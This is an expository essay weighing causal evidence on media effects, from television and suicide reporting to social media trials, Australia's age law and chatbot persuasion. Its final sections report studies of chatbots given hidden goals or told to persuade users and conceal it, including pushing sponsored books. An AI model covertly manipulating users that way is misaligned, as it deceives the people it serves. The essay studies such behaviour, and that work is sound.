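Gentzkow and Shapiro found a way to deal with lasting differences between cities. In an invented example, City A has better schools than City B, so without television its pupils would average 110 points on a test and City B's would average 100. Five preschool years with television lower a child's score by 5 points. City A got television in 1948 and City B in 1954, and all the pupils take the test in 1965.

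| | Twelfth graders, born in 1948 | Sixth graders, born in 1954 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **City A** (television from 1948) | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| **City B** (television from 1954) | 100 | 95 | 5 |

If researchers compare only the twelfth graders, television looks beneficial, because those who grew up with it score 5 points higher. Comparing older and younger pupils within each city removes the effect of the better schools. City B's older pupils, who missed television, score 5 points higher than its younger ones, while City A has no such gap. Subtracting City A's gap of zero from City B's gives the true harm, 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

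Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to more than 300,000 American pupils tested in 1965. They estimated that an extra year of television before school age raised average scores by about 0.02 SD, an effect not distinguishable from zero. They could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 SD a year. For comparison, they calculate that the Perry Preschool programme, an experiment with poor children, raised later achievement by about 0.25 SD for each year of teaching.

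The effect varied around this average. Television helped most when children's families did not speak English at home, their mothers had not finished high school, or they were not white. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that the effect depends on what television replaces. An hour of *Howdy Doody* may teach new words to a child who would otherwise hear little English, but it may replace a bedtime story for a professor's child. They think the effect may even have been negative for children from the richest home environments.

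The method would fail if something else had changed the gap between older and younger pupils in the places that got television late. If City B's primary schools had deteriorated after 1954, for example, its younger pupils would have done worse, and the decline would have looked like an effect of television. The timing also wasn't random, because the commission gave priority to larger populations and broadcasters preferred places with money to spend. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore allowed population and income to affect each school grade differently.

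They then checked whether the remaining differences in exposure were related to anything else that affects scores. No family characteristic was significantly related to these differences. One of 12 teacher characteristics was, but with so many tests that could easily be chance. They acknowledge that this kind of check can't cover factors that weren't recorded.

They also limit the result to preschool viewing, long-term effects and the programmes of the 1950s. The groups they compared differed by only about a year of exposure, so the study can't exclude a harm of 0.03 SD a year, which would add up to 0.15 SD over five years if it accumulated evenly.

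When television arrives in some towns before others, comparing the towns captures any effect on children who never watch, which even a good randomised trial of individuals would miss. But the comparison is possible only for the short time before every town has television. Felton adds that before-and-after comparisons of whole communities rest on assumptions that are most believable over short periods. Economists have since used staggered arrival to study Facebook, which opened at one college after another.

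### Reports of suicide

The claim that news of a suicide can lead to more suicides is much narrower than the claim about violent television, and it has held up better. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe. Werther kills himself, and young readers were said to have done the same.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the better studies that compared deaths before and after news reports. In the period after reports of a celebrity's suicide, usually about four weeks, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). In a country with 500 suicides a month, that means 65 more deaths. Where the reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

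An earlier review found the effect in only 36% of 55 studies, but counting studies this way has the same weakness as Freedman's count. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the numbers of deaths instead. They found signs of publication bias, so the true rise may be somewhat smaller. The results also varied widely from study to study.

General reporting on suicide had no detectable effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change in suicides, well within the margin of error. This is a weak test because one more article adds little to what people have already read, and most of those studies followed deaths for only about a day. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues don't rule out harm from particular kinds of article.

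Researchers who study suicide reporting infer cause largely from close timing. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) used daily figures for South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. Unemployment, family breakdown and mental illness also cause suicides, but none of them suddenly increases across a whole country the day after a celebrity dies. The rise was also larger among people of the celebrity's own sex, which a general worsening of the national mood would not explain. According to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, the effect occurs mainly after the suicides of entertainers and politicians, and not after those of notorious criminals or business leaders.

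Two doubts remain. Coroners might be more willing to record an ambiguous death as suicide when the subject is in the news. Some who died might have killed themselves a few months later anyway, and the pooled studies couldn't show that because they stop at two months.

In Vienna, suicides on the underground increased in the mid-1980s, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987 Austrian suicide-prevention experts gave journalists guidelines for reporting these deaths. The papers cut their coverage or dropped it, and the suicides soon fell steeply. One city without a comparison group is weak evidence by itself, since an unusual peak often subsides on its own. But it tests the claim from the other direction, by showing what happened when coverage was reduced. Many countries now have similar guidelines, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues consider them the best available measure for whole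 populations, although some journalists still find the evidence unconvincing.

### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Fiction has been harder to assess. In the spring of 2017, Netflix released "13 Reasons Why", a series about a high school girl who kills herself. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues used suicide figures for the years before the release to forecast suicides for the rest of 2017, a method known as interrupted time series. More Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide than forecast, in April and over the following months. The excess was entirely among boys.

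Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, looks for three signs of imitation. Deaths should rise soon after the broadcast, among people who resemble the character, and if possible by a similar method. The finding for boys fit the first two poorly. Suicides among boys had risen just as much in March, before the series came out, and the character was a girl. Romer also notes that suicide among young men had been increasing for years, by 20% between 2016 and 2017 alone, while the forecast was based on a nearly flat trend. Any forecast like that would have made 2017 look unusual even if the series had never been released.

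Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys might identify with a girl's distress, and that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age because they use more lethal methods. According to Romer, they also argued that advance publicity could explain the rise in March. He answered that no contagion researcher would expect a trailer to have as much effect as the series.

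Romer's argument is stronger, since a cause has to come before its effect and Bridge's team explained the March deaths only after seeing them. But his method could hide a slow effect, though probably not a sudden one in April. He estimated the long-term trend from all five years of data, including the nine months after the release. If the series had caused a lasting increase, he would have subtracted some of it along with the trend.

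He found a small rise in April among girls, whom the series was more likely to harm, but it could easily have been due to chance. The series may also have helped some viewers. In a survey that Romer worked on, some vulnerable viewers who watched the whole second season felt less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched, while those who stopped partway did worse. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series, describes a Canadian study that found 40 more suicides than expected among young people in Ontario, an increase of 18%, but no increase in suicides by the method shown on screen.

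News reports of celebrity suicides provide better evidence of cause because researchers have been able to compare dozens of them, on dates nobody could choose. The content is specific, and a death is a far clearer outcome than a punch at an inflatable doll. By contrast, "13 Reasons Why" had only one release date per season, and suicides were already rising.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

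By the late 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer, in which case smoking would not be the cause. Nobody could run a trial to refute him, so in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the link.

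Imagine that smoking has no effect on cancer. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, which multiplies the risk of cancer by k. Smokers will then get cancer more often than non-smokers by this ratio:

(1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀)

However large k is, the ratio can't exceed p₁/p₀, which is how many times as common the gene is among smokers as among non-smokers. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by 10, smokers will have 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. If the gene multiplies the risk by 100, they will have 8.3 times the risk, still below the limit of 9. The ratio can't exceed k either. To explain away a ninefold risk, a confounder must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers and multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold, and nobody had found anything like that.

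Confounding can explain a risk ratio of 1.2 much more easily. A powerful enough confounder need only be 1.2 times as common among exposed people as among the unexposed. For example, a trait that triples the risk and is found in 60% of exposed people and 40% of the others would produce a ratio of 1.22 even if the exposure had no effect. In media research, a troubled home could easily be such a trait.

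In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding combined the two requirements into one number, the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking, this gives 9 + √72, or about 17.5. For a ratio of 1.2, it gives 1.2 + √0.24, or about 1.7.

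| Observed association | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 9 | 17.5 |
| Five or more hours of social media a day and depression, British 14-year-olds | 2 | 3.4 |
| Celebrity suicide report and suicides by the same method | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| The example of a weak association | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Celebrity suicide report and all suicides | 1.13 | 1.5 |

A confounder as strong as the E-value could explain away an association only under the most favourable conditions, so a real one would usually have to be stronger. Researchers sometimes use a looser test. *The impossible confounder*, a paper on COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the confounder's associations with the exposure and the outcome, multiplied together, reach the observed ratio. Suppose a confounder were three times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and tripled the risk of disease. It would pass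 this test for an observed ratio of 9 (3 × 3), but it could account for a ratio of at most 1.8.

E-values address only confounding, not biased measurement or the possibility that depressed teenagers turn to social media for company. They also don't reflect a study's design, which is why celebrity suicides come last in the table even though the evidence on them is better than the evidence on social media. A weak confounder could explain the celebrity-suicide association, but it would have to appear on the same day as the news in one country after another.

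### Bradford Hill's considerations

Cornfield's argument was one part of the case against cigarettes. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped discover their link to lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. He did not mean that a claim had to satisfy a set number of them. Three of them are whether the claim is biologically plausible, fits what else scientists know and resembles a known case. These are less useful than the other six for judging worries about media, because such worries satisfy them too easily, as the Melbourne dentist's did about radio serials and children's teeth.

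| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | Celebrity suicide reports | Violent television |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength** | Nine times the risk | 1.13 times the risk | Correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 with severe violence, by its critics' estimate |
| **Consistency** | Study after study found the link | Clear on average, but the size varies widely | Aggression rose in Notel but not on St Helena |
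| **Specificity** | Far stronger than for most other diseases | Larger for the same method and the same sex | Larceny rose when television arrived, but violent crime did not |
| **Timing** | Smoking comes decades earlier | Deaths rise within days | Viewing comes before adult aggression, but so do many other possible causes |
| **Gradient** | Heavier smokers have higher risks | Little sign that each additional ordinary article matters | Children who watched more violence were more aggressive as adults |
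| **Removing the cause** | Risk falls in people who quit | Underground suicides fell in Vienna after the guidelines | Hardly tested |

The evidence on smoking is strong in every row, and its separate lines had different weaknesses. Fisher's gene might explain why smokers get more cancer, but not why their risk falls when they quit. Felton recommends the same approach for social media, but warns that adding more studies with the same flaw achieves nothing. Ten more surveys that lack the same control, for example, would all be wrong in the same direction.

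### What AI claims could show

Researchers could test some claims about AI using the kind of close timing that makes the suicide research persuasive. Companies keep dated records of conversations, and they change their products for millions of people at once. If a company released a more flattering version of a chatbot and withdrew it three weeks later, researchers could check whether signs of distress rose and fell with it. Users' personalities and family troubles would not have changed on those two dates. Researchers could also examine a particular kind of reply instead of total hours of use, much as suicide researchers separated celebrity suicides from general coverage.

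A large risk ratio will be harder to find and harder to trust for chatbots. If they make the average user slightly lonelier, the ratio will probably be nearer to 1.2 than to 9, and adding controls to a survey won't establish whether chatbots are the cause. The ratio might be high for suicides among people who had confided in a chatbot, but many of them may have been suicidal already, and that confounder is enormous. Suppose 60% of those who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already suicidal, compared with 5% of other users, and being suicidal multiplies the risk of dying by suicide by 20. The first group would then be more than six times as likely to die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect.

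Television arrived one region at a time under a licensing freeze, but ChatGPT was available in much of the world within months, so differences in use mostly reflect people's choices. Schools that adopt or ban AI systems at different times offer a closer parallel to television, as long as they aren't reacting to problems their pupils already have. Felton suggests randomly assigning access to generative AI to whole groups, which nobody could have done with cigarettes.

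## What social media experiments and bans can show

Researchers have often randomly assigned adults to give up social media for a few weeks, which avoids the confounding that weakens surveys and cohort studies. Most of these trials have found small benefits or none, and critics of Haidt cite them as evidence that social media can't be doing much damage. That conclusion follows only if giving up social media for a few weeks as an adult has similar effects to growing up without it.

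### Paying people to log off

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

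Two members of that team then led a trial about 20 times as large, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran it with Meta before the 2020 presidential election and recruited adults who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% of participants to stay off that platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for the first week only. Because both groups took a break, both knew they were in a study of quitting, which lowers the risk that one group reported feeling better because it expected to. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

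| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value on its own | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| After adjusting for the trial's 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Where the freed time went | About three-quarters to other apps | All of it to other apps |

Most of the 61 outcomes were political. After the adjustment, only the Facebook result met the team's threshold of 0.05.

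Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD moves the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If 10% of users started above a cut-off for depression, the same improvement would reduce that share to about 9%. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a meta-analysis the team cites.

The last row of the table shows that people who left Instagram spent no more time off their phones than before, so the Instagram figure measures the effect of replacing Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. If all these apps were equally harmful, switching from one to another would have no effect, however large the harm.

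Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram than other users did (0.111 SD), which fits the common worry about Instagram and young women. But the team had not planned to examine this group, and the differences between the four age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most.

Allcott and Gentzkow's team also used their data to test non-experimental methods. They analysed the same participants as if there had been no experiment, first by comparing different people and then by following changes within each person. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This gives some reason to doubt the cohort studies of teenagers, although those studies cover much longer periods, and a six-week trial may not give the right answer for such periods either.

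Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and they may differ from other users in ways the team could not correct for. Several authors work for Meta, but the academic authors took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text.

Seven earlier trials of at least a week had an average effect of 0.11 SD. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in one with 140, and such scatter is normal in small samples. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a newer review that found no average effect of giving up social media. A pool of small trials could easily miss an effect of 0.06 SD, so on this point the one very large trial is better evidence. More data will come from a two-week trial in 23 countries with a target of more than 8,000 participants, described in CSMaP's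 *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*. Researchers have also begun to pay people to give up AI, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

### A detox without a control group

A much smaller study had far more striking results. Researchers invited 373 young adults to take a week off social media, and 295 chose to do so. Their symptoms of anxiety fell by 16.1%, depression by 24.8% and insomnia by 14.5%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025). Loneliness did not improve. ICT&Health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being* points out that the study had no randomised control group and that many volunteers probably expected to feel better.

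Expectation could explain part of the fall, and so could the timing of people's decisions. Suppose everyone's anxiety score is 6 in a good week and 10 in a bad one, and good and bad weeks are equally common. If 80% of the people having a bad week volunteer for a detox, but only 40% of those having a good week do, the volunteers will start with an average of 8.7. A week later, half of them will be having a bad week, and their average will be 8. Their anxiety would have fallen by about 8% even if the detox did nothing. Comparing the 295 with the 78 who declined would not solve this, because people's reasons for accepting or declining may also affect their mood.

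The percentages also make the results hard to compare with those of other trials. If the average depression score was 4, a fall of 24.8% would be about 0.25 SD with an SD of 4, and about 0.5 SD with an SD of 2.

A study with no control group can miss a real benefit as well as report a false one. During the 2020 campaign, the control groups' emotional state worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. People who left Facebook were better off than their control group by slightly less than that, so they probably felt no better at the end of the campaign than at the start. Without a control group, the researchers would have concluded that leaving Facebook did not help.

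### What a few weeks off can miss

In the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is harming whole populations. They attribute this harm to joining as a child, staying for years and growing up among others who did the same. Felton therefore doubts that short trials in which people quit social media can refute their argument.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues make a similar case in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025). The group includes Orben, whose specification curves made the correlations look so small. They imagine a study that asks long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would speak Spanish almost as well as before. This would not show that Duolingo had taught them nothing, because removing a cause does not necessarily undo its effect, at least not quickly.

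A recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides some evidence that a feed algorithm can have lasting effects. Researchers switched some users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm, and those users' political attitudes changed. Users who were switched the other way showed no detectable change, as one would expect if the algorithm's effects persist after it is turned off. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have been different kinds of people. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the effects differ.

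Timing can mislead in other ways. A smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and gains weight, so a two-week trial might make smoking look good for people. Felton also mentions the opposite possibility, that a break from social media may lift people's mood because the change is new, and the benefit may wear off.

The third difference is scale. Felton compares quitting social media alone to giving up cigarettes in a badly ventilated building where everyone else smokes, though he isn't suggesting the two are equally harmful. A girl who deletes her apps may still see upsetting posts on her friends' phones. What her friends read may make them more anxious, and their mood may affect hers. If they mostly talk online, she may also be left out.

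Felton defines the two effects formally, and a simplified version is enough here. Let Y(own, others) be a girl's loneliness score, which depends on what she does and what her schoolmates do:

- Local effect of quitting = Y(quit, use) − Y(use, use)
- Global effect of quitting = Y(quit, quit) − Y(use, use)

Suppose a student scores 50 on a loneliness scale when everyone in her school uses social media. If she alone quits, avoiding unpleasant posts lowers her score by 2, but missing her friends' conversations raises it by 3, so she scores 51. If the whole school quits, her friends start meeting in person again and her score falls to 46. The local effect is +1 and the global effect is −4. A trial of individuals would correctly find that quitting made people slightly lonelier, but a headteacher would be wrong to conclude from it that social media was good for the school.

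Spillover of this kind can be much larger than the direct effect. Before an American election, Facebook researchers let some users share that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced 60,000 additional votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends.

Trials can also overestimate the effect of everyone quitting. Suppose universities admit the top tenth of applicants. A student who quits alone and gains an hour a day for homework improves her chances, but if everyone quits, nobody's chances improve. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that trials can overestimate effects, but they expect underestimates to be more common on social media. This is plausible for loneliness and other outcomes that depend on where one's friends are, but less obvious for sleep, which a teenager can probably improve without anyone else's cooperation.

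### Could this argument excuse any result?

Someone who believes social media is harmful could use these points to dismiss every disappointing trial as too short, too late or too small in scale. Supporters of the general aggression model sometimes explained away null results in much the same way.

But the argument does make predictions, and some results would count against it:

- **Whole groups quit and gain no more than people who quit alone.** Felton says that if scale matters, studies of groups should find larger effects than similar studies of individuals. Most members of the groups would have to comply for this to be a fair test.
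- **Teenagers who abstain do equally well whether few or nearly all of their schoolmates use social media.** This would be evidence against spillover, as long as the schools were otherwise alike.
- **Children who joined at 16 are no healthier at 18 than similar children who joined at 12.** It would then be hard to maintain that early use does lasting damage.
- **A country keeps most children off for years, and their mental health follows the same path as in similar countries.** This would count against nearly every version of the claim.

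Supporters should also state how much larger they expect the global effect to be. On a standard questionnaire, the distress of Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. For people of that age, the benefit of leaving Instagram in the 2020 trial was about 17% as large. For Instagram to explain the whole decline, the effect of mass, long-term use would have to be about six times the effect in the trial. To explain a quarter of the decline, it would have to be about one and a half times as large. These multiples are rough because the trial used different questions. The trials are therefore compatible with social media explaining some of the decline even if spillover is small, but explaining nearly all of it would require large spillover.

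### When whole groups join or quit

Facebook opened at one American college after another in 2004 and 2005. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had used the arrival of television, and estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Their study fits Haidt's claim better than a quitting trial does, because the students were joining for the first time, along with their classmates.

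The campus estimate is about 40% larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020, as we would expect if joining as a group does more harm than quitting alone can undo. But the gap is modest, since the campus estimate would have been around 0.34 SD if spillover had multiplied Facebook's effect as much as it multiplied votes. The comparison is also rough. Facebook in 2005 had no news feed and less than a hundredth as many users as it later had, and its effect on 19-year-olds then may be weak evidence of Instagram's effect on 13-year-olds now.

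Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have studied social exclusion, which is one way a group's use of a platform could harm someone who abstains. They describe a collective trap, in which each student stays on a platform because the others are there, although all of them might prefer that it didn't exist. Felton finds their evidence for such traps compelling. If he is right, the fact that people keep using an app, or want a lot of money to leave it, is poor evidence that it makes them better off. But people can wish an app didn't exist for many reasons, so a trap doesn't establish that the app causes depression.

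A trial in Indonesia compared quitting social media alone with quitting as a household. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), a report by the Indonesian polling firm SMRC on its work with Princeton University, describes the trial of 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals. The researchers asked 399 of them to give up five platforms for a month and another 701 to do so together with the other adults in their household. The remaining 402, the control group, carried on as usual. The table gives the change in each group's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the change in the control group's score. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant in the main analysis.

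| | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being | +0.8 | +1.6* |
| Positive feelings | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6* |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5* | +3.9* |

Most rows favour quitting together, but depression fell further among people who quit alone. SMRC concludes that collective quitting has broader benefits because it had three significant effects and quitting alone had one, but those counts don't establish that. The household group was nearly twice as large, so the same effect would more easily reach significance there, and SMRC reports no direct test of the difference between the groups.

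The trial may also have understated the benefit of quitting together. Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied. Most of the friends and colleagues people use social media with also live elsewhere, so a household may be the wrong group to study. The results give some support to Felton's prediction but do not establish it.

A trial in Bradford, England, should be more informative because it involves teenagers and the people they spend their days with. About 4,000 pupils are to take part for six weeks, and the main outcome is anxiety. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite it as an ongoing example of assigning groups instead of individuals, and it had no results when they wrote.

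If anxiety falls, the Bradford trial will provide some of the best evidence so far that restricting social media helps teenagers. If it doesn't, the result will count against the idea that teenagers recover quickly once their schoolmates cut down too, but it won't show whether years of use do damage that six weeks of reduced use can't repair.

### Australia's under-16 law

In December 2025 Australia began enforcing a minimum age of 16 for accounts on ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children out can face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children under 16 can still view anything the platforms show without an account. Unlike the trials, the law seemed to offer a change that affected a whole generation at once.

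In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 adolescents just before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The most common age check they reported was a question asking their age. Some used another person's account or a fake one, but hardly any used a virtual private network to disguise their location. In a survey of parents, the Australian regulator similarly found that as many as seven in ten children had kept their accounts.

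Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to estimate the law's effect. This method compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A boy who turned 16 last month is much like one who will turn 16 next month, but the law restricts only the younger one. If the law works, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

Barnes and colleagues found no detectable jump, but the study could hardly have detected one, and they acknowledge that it was too small. Most participants were too far from their sixteenth birthday to be useful, and the main comparison included only 49 adolescents below the cut-off and 38 above it. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83. That range includes almost every possible effect of the law, from ending nearly all daily use to greatly increasing it.

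Their simpler figures suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among participants aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced daily use by 18 points. But nobody knows why use rose among the older participants. At 16, Australians can also start learning to drive and, in many cases, leave school, which may affect how they spend their time.

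Spillover makes the comparison even harder. If a 16-year-old's younger friends leave Instagram, he may use it less too. The difference between teenagers on either side of the cut-off would then shrink even though the law was working.

This is weak evidence about whether social media harms teenagers. Suppose that giving up daily use improves a teenager's mood by 0.2 SD and that the law caused the whole 9-point fall in daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds. The average mood of that age group would then improve by only 0.018 SD, less than a third of the effect in the Facebook trial, which took nearly 20,000 people to measure. Finding that Australian teenagers are no happier next year would therefore not show that social media is harmless. A large improvement while most of them still have their accounts would probably have another cause. The survey is more useful as evidence that few children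 will leave if a government relies on platforms to ask them their age.

Barnes and colleagues plan another survey a year after the law took effect. They suggest that the law may most benefit children who are too young to have started using social media. If the platforms do keep those children out until they are 16, researchers will be able to study a generation who joined late and whose friends did too. This would come close to the trial Felton considers ideal, but researchers would need to compare the results with those from similar countries without such a law. There may soon be fewer such countries, because Britain announced plans for its own under-16 restrictions in June 2026 and France's National Assembly has voted for a minimum age of 15.

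## Whether interactivity and personalisation make AI different

Studies of older media have mostly found small average effects, but people who worry about AI often argue that those studies don't apply. A television programme is the same for everyone who watches it, whereas a chatbot answers each user individually and may also have a record of the user's age, job and earlier conversations. If these features make AI far more influential, the small effects of television or Facebook are a poor guide to the effects of chatbots.

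### Earlier claims that a medium was different

Sidonie Gruenberg made an argument of this kind about radio in 1935. She thought it worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out" (quoted in Orben). Critics also accused radio of crowding out reading, according to *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, although novels had alarmed earlier critics. Wartella and Jennings (2000) write in *Children and Computers* that film, radio, television and computers also arrived with promises that they would help educate children.

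Gruenberg was right that parents found radio harder to control than a trip to the cinema, but a new feature doesn't necessarily make a medium more harmful. Showing that a new medium is more harmful requires comparing its effects with those of the older one.

Video games were said to differ from earlier media because they are interactive. In 2005, California passed a law against selling or renting violent games to children, partly on the grounds that the player takes part in the violence. The US Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that interactive stories were nothing new, since children had been choosing their own plots in adventure books since 1969. He called participation in the violence "more a matter of degree than of kind".

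Samuel Alito also voted against the law, but only because he thought it too vague. He warned the Court not to assume that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing". He compared someone reading about Raskolnikov's axe murder of a pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* with an imagined game player who has to decide whether to kill her, swings the axe with his own arm and hears it land. Even a game developers' association that supported the industry had told the Court that games were "far more concretely interactive" than literature.

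Alito was surely right that the two experiences differ, and the majority admitted this in a footnote, but he gave no evidence that the difference makes games more harmful. Craig Anderson, whose research California relied on, had testified in a similar case that violent games and violent television had effects of about the same size. If taking part increased the harm, games should have had larger effects. The comparison is rough because Anderson's estimates for games were probably too high, as the dispute over publication bias showed, but it doesn't support the claim about interactivity.

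California's law on violent games restricted speech, so the state had to prove the law was necessary, and Scalia wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The Court was willing to risk missing a harm to protect speech, and its ruling did not declare the games safe.

These episodes are a reason to doubt anyone who infers greater harm from novelty alone, but new features can matter. In Facebook's voting experiment, for example, sharing among friends multiplied the effect, and television had no such feature.

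### Five claims instead of one

"AI is different" combines at least five claims, and each predicts something that researchers can test.

| Feature of the chatbot | Prediction |
|---|---|
| **It answers back** | Arguments change people's minds more in a conversation than on a page |
| **It adapts to the user** | A chatbot with a user's personal details influences that user more than the same chatbot without them |
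| **It remembers** | Influence grows faster over repeated conversations if the chatbot keeps a record of earlier ones |
| **It agrees too readily** | Users of a flattering version become surer that they are right than users of a franker version |
| **It seems like a person** | A warm, human manner increases trust or compliance even if the content is the same |

Some of these features are older than chatbots. Games respond to the player, and social media feeds adapt to the user.

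### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the first claim. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, chatbots tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Other participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model.

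A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with about 6.9 for a written message from the same model, so the conversation was 52% more persuasive. With GPT-4o, an older model, a conversation moved opinions 2.9 points more than a written message did, a 41% difference. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

This is good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a short text does, but weaker evidence that the exchange is responsible, because a chatbot can make many more arguments in nine minutes than fit into 200 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, 10 to 12 extra claims would account for the whole advantage, and one model averaged more than 25 claims per conversation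 when the researchers told it to use information. The rate comes from a correlation, so the calculation shows only that the number of claims is a plausible explanation. Researchers could test this explanation by asking some participants to read a transcript of somebody else's conversation.

Chatbots are more persuasive than static text on some subjects, but not on all. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards in nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy and investment, the chatbot changed beliefs more often than the cards did. On health supplements, the results were mixed. One version of the chatbot, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. Participants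 in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

Some researchers make larger claims without the comparison needed to support them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings moved in the intended direction, and the shift was still present two weeks later.

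The team suggests that AI may persuade more durably than people do because it can tailor its arguments so precisely. But no participant heard the arguments from a person or read them on a page, and the control chatbot discussed topics other than morality, so the experiment can't show whether AI persuades more durably than people. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot was pushing them in the same direction, although the team reports that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation.

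### A chatbot that sells books

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so a study of actual choices is useful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

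| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |

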